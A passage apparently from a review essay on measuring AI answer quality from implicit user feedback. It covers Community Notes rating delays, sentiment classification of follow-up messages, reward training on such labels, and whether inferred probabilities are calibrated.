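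*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of a sample of 30,000 notes on health never collected enough ratings to get a verdict. The first note came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and the rating phase took another 7.2 hours, by which time many readers had already seen the post.

Goyal and colleagues propose to speed this up by giving more weight to raters whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, follow the estimated quality of notes. This resembles Dawid-Skene, except that raters get no credit for agreeing with their own side. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 American election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current algorithm's accuracy. Accuracy here can only mean closeness to the estimate that many more ratings would give, so if most raters share a mistake, the new version may reach that mistake with fewer ratings.

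### Follow-up messages and other behaviour

Users who never press a rating button may still write "thanks, that worked" or "no, I asked for the other file". Nam and colleagues had an AI model classify the developers' messages by sentiment, treating each one as a comment on the previous reply. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number with a thumbs reaction. About seven in eight of these signals were negative. People have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by giving praise, so the share of positive messages is no better than the share of thumbs-up as an estimate of quality.

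The AI's labels could be compared directly with thumbs on only 32 turns. They agreed more often than chance would predict, and the reported test result implies a correlation of about 0.5. In a separate check, the AI's labels matched those of two human readers 75% of the time overall, 85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones. Developers with more negative messages were slightly less likely to keep using the tool (a correlation of 0.15).

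Other studies check the AI's reading against people who weren't in the conversation. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), AI scores for user satisfaction agreed with the researchers' review in over 87% of cases, but both could be wrong about how the user felt.

Users' own ratings are also an imperfect measure. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people were much more lenient when they gave a rating than when an AI interviewer asked about their experience, and that their ratings correlated only weakly with their interview answers.

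*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward function on users' follow-up messages, which an AI has classified by how satisfied the user seems. When a message such as "Okay, next question" shows no attitude, the AI's instructions let it judge the quality of the preceding reply instead. The label is then the AI's opinion, but it appears in the data as the user's.

It isn't yet clear how much follow-up messages help in training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained a model on what users said was wrong as well as whether they were pleased. This improved its answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models given the user's feedback fixed 9–32% more problems than models that revised their replies without it. But AI judges often preferred the replies written without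 feedback, so some of the disappointing results may be due to the judges.

Clicks and edits are useful in fewer settings. Nam and colleagues note that the rate at which programmers accept suggestions is a good measure for autocomplete, where each suggestion is a yes-or-no choice, but not for conversation, where there may be nothing to accept. They suggest using message sentiment to test whether heavy rewriting of code or repeated requests for a new answer are signs of frustration. They found that conversations with negative sentiment were longer, at about ten turns compared with six for positive ones.

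### Checking for calibration

Independent judgments of a sample of answers would also show whether the probabilities inferred from reactions are calibrated. OpenAI doesn't describe such a check for its thumbs signal, and Nam and colleagues tested labels, not probabilities. A Community Notes score of 0.40 is a position on the rating scale, not a probability. Someone would have to fact-check a sample of notes at each score to estimate how likely a note with that score is to be accurate.

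Meta's model outputs a probability that a reply will get a heart, but the raw number is far too high. The researchers raised the share of hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough examples. This multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111. If the model is calibrated on its training data, a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%.

Han and colleagues tested the predictions on ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. Each version's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts among live users. This makes the model useful for choosing between versions, but the correlation would be just as high if every prediction were a hundred times too large.

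Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation comes closest to testing calibration. At one level of bias, their 95% intervals for overall quality contained the true value in all 50 trials. The intervals are for the average over all answers, so they don't show how likely any particular answer is to be good.
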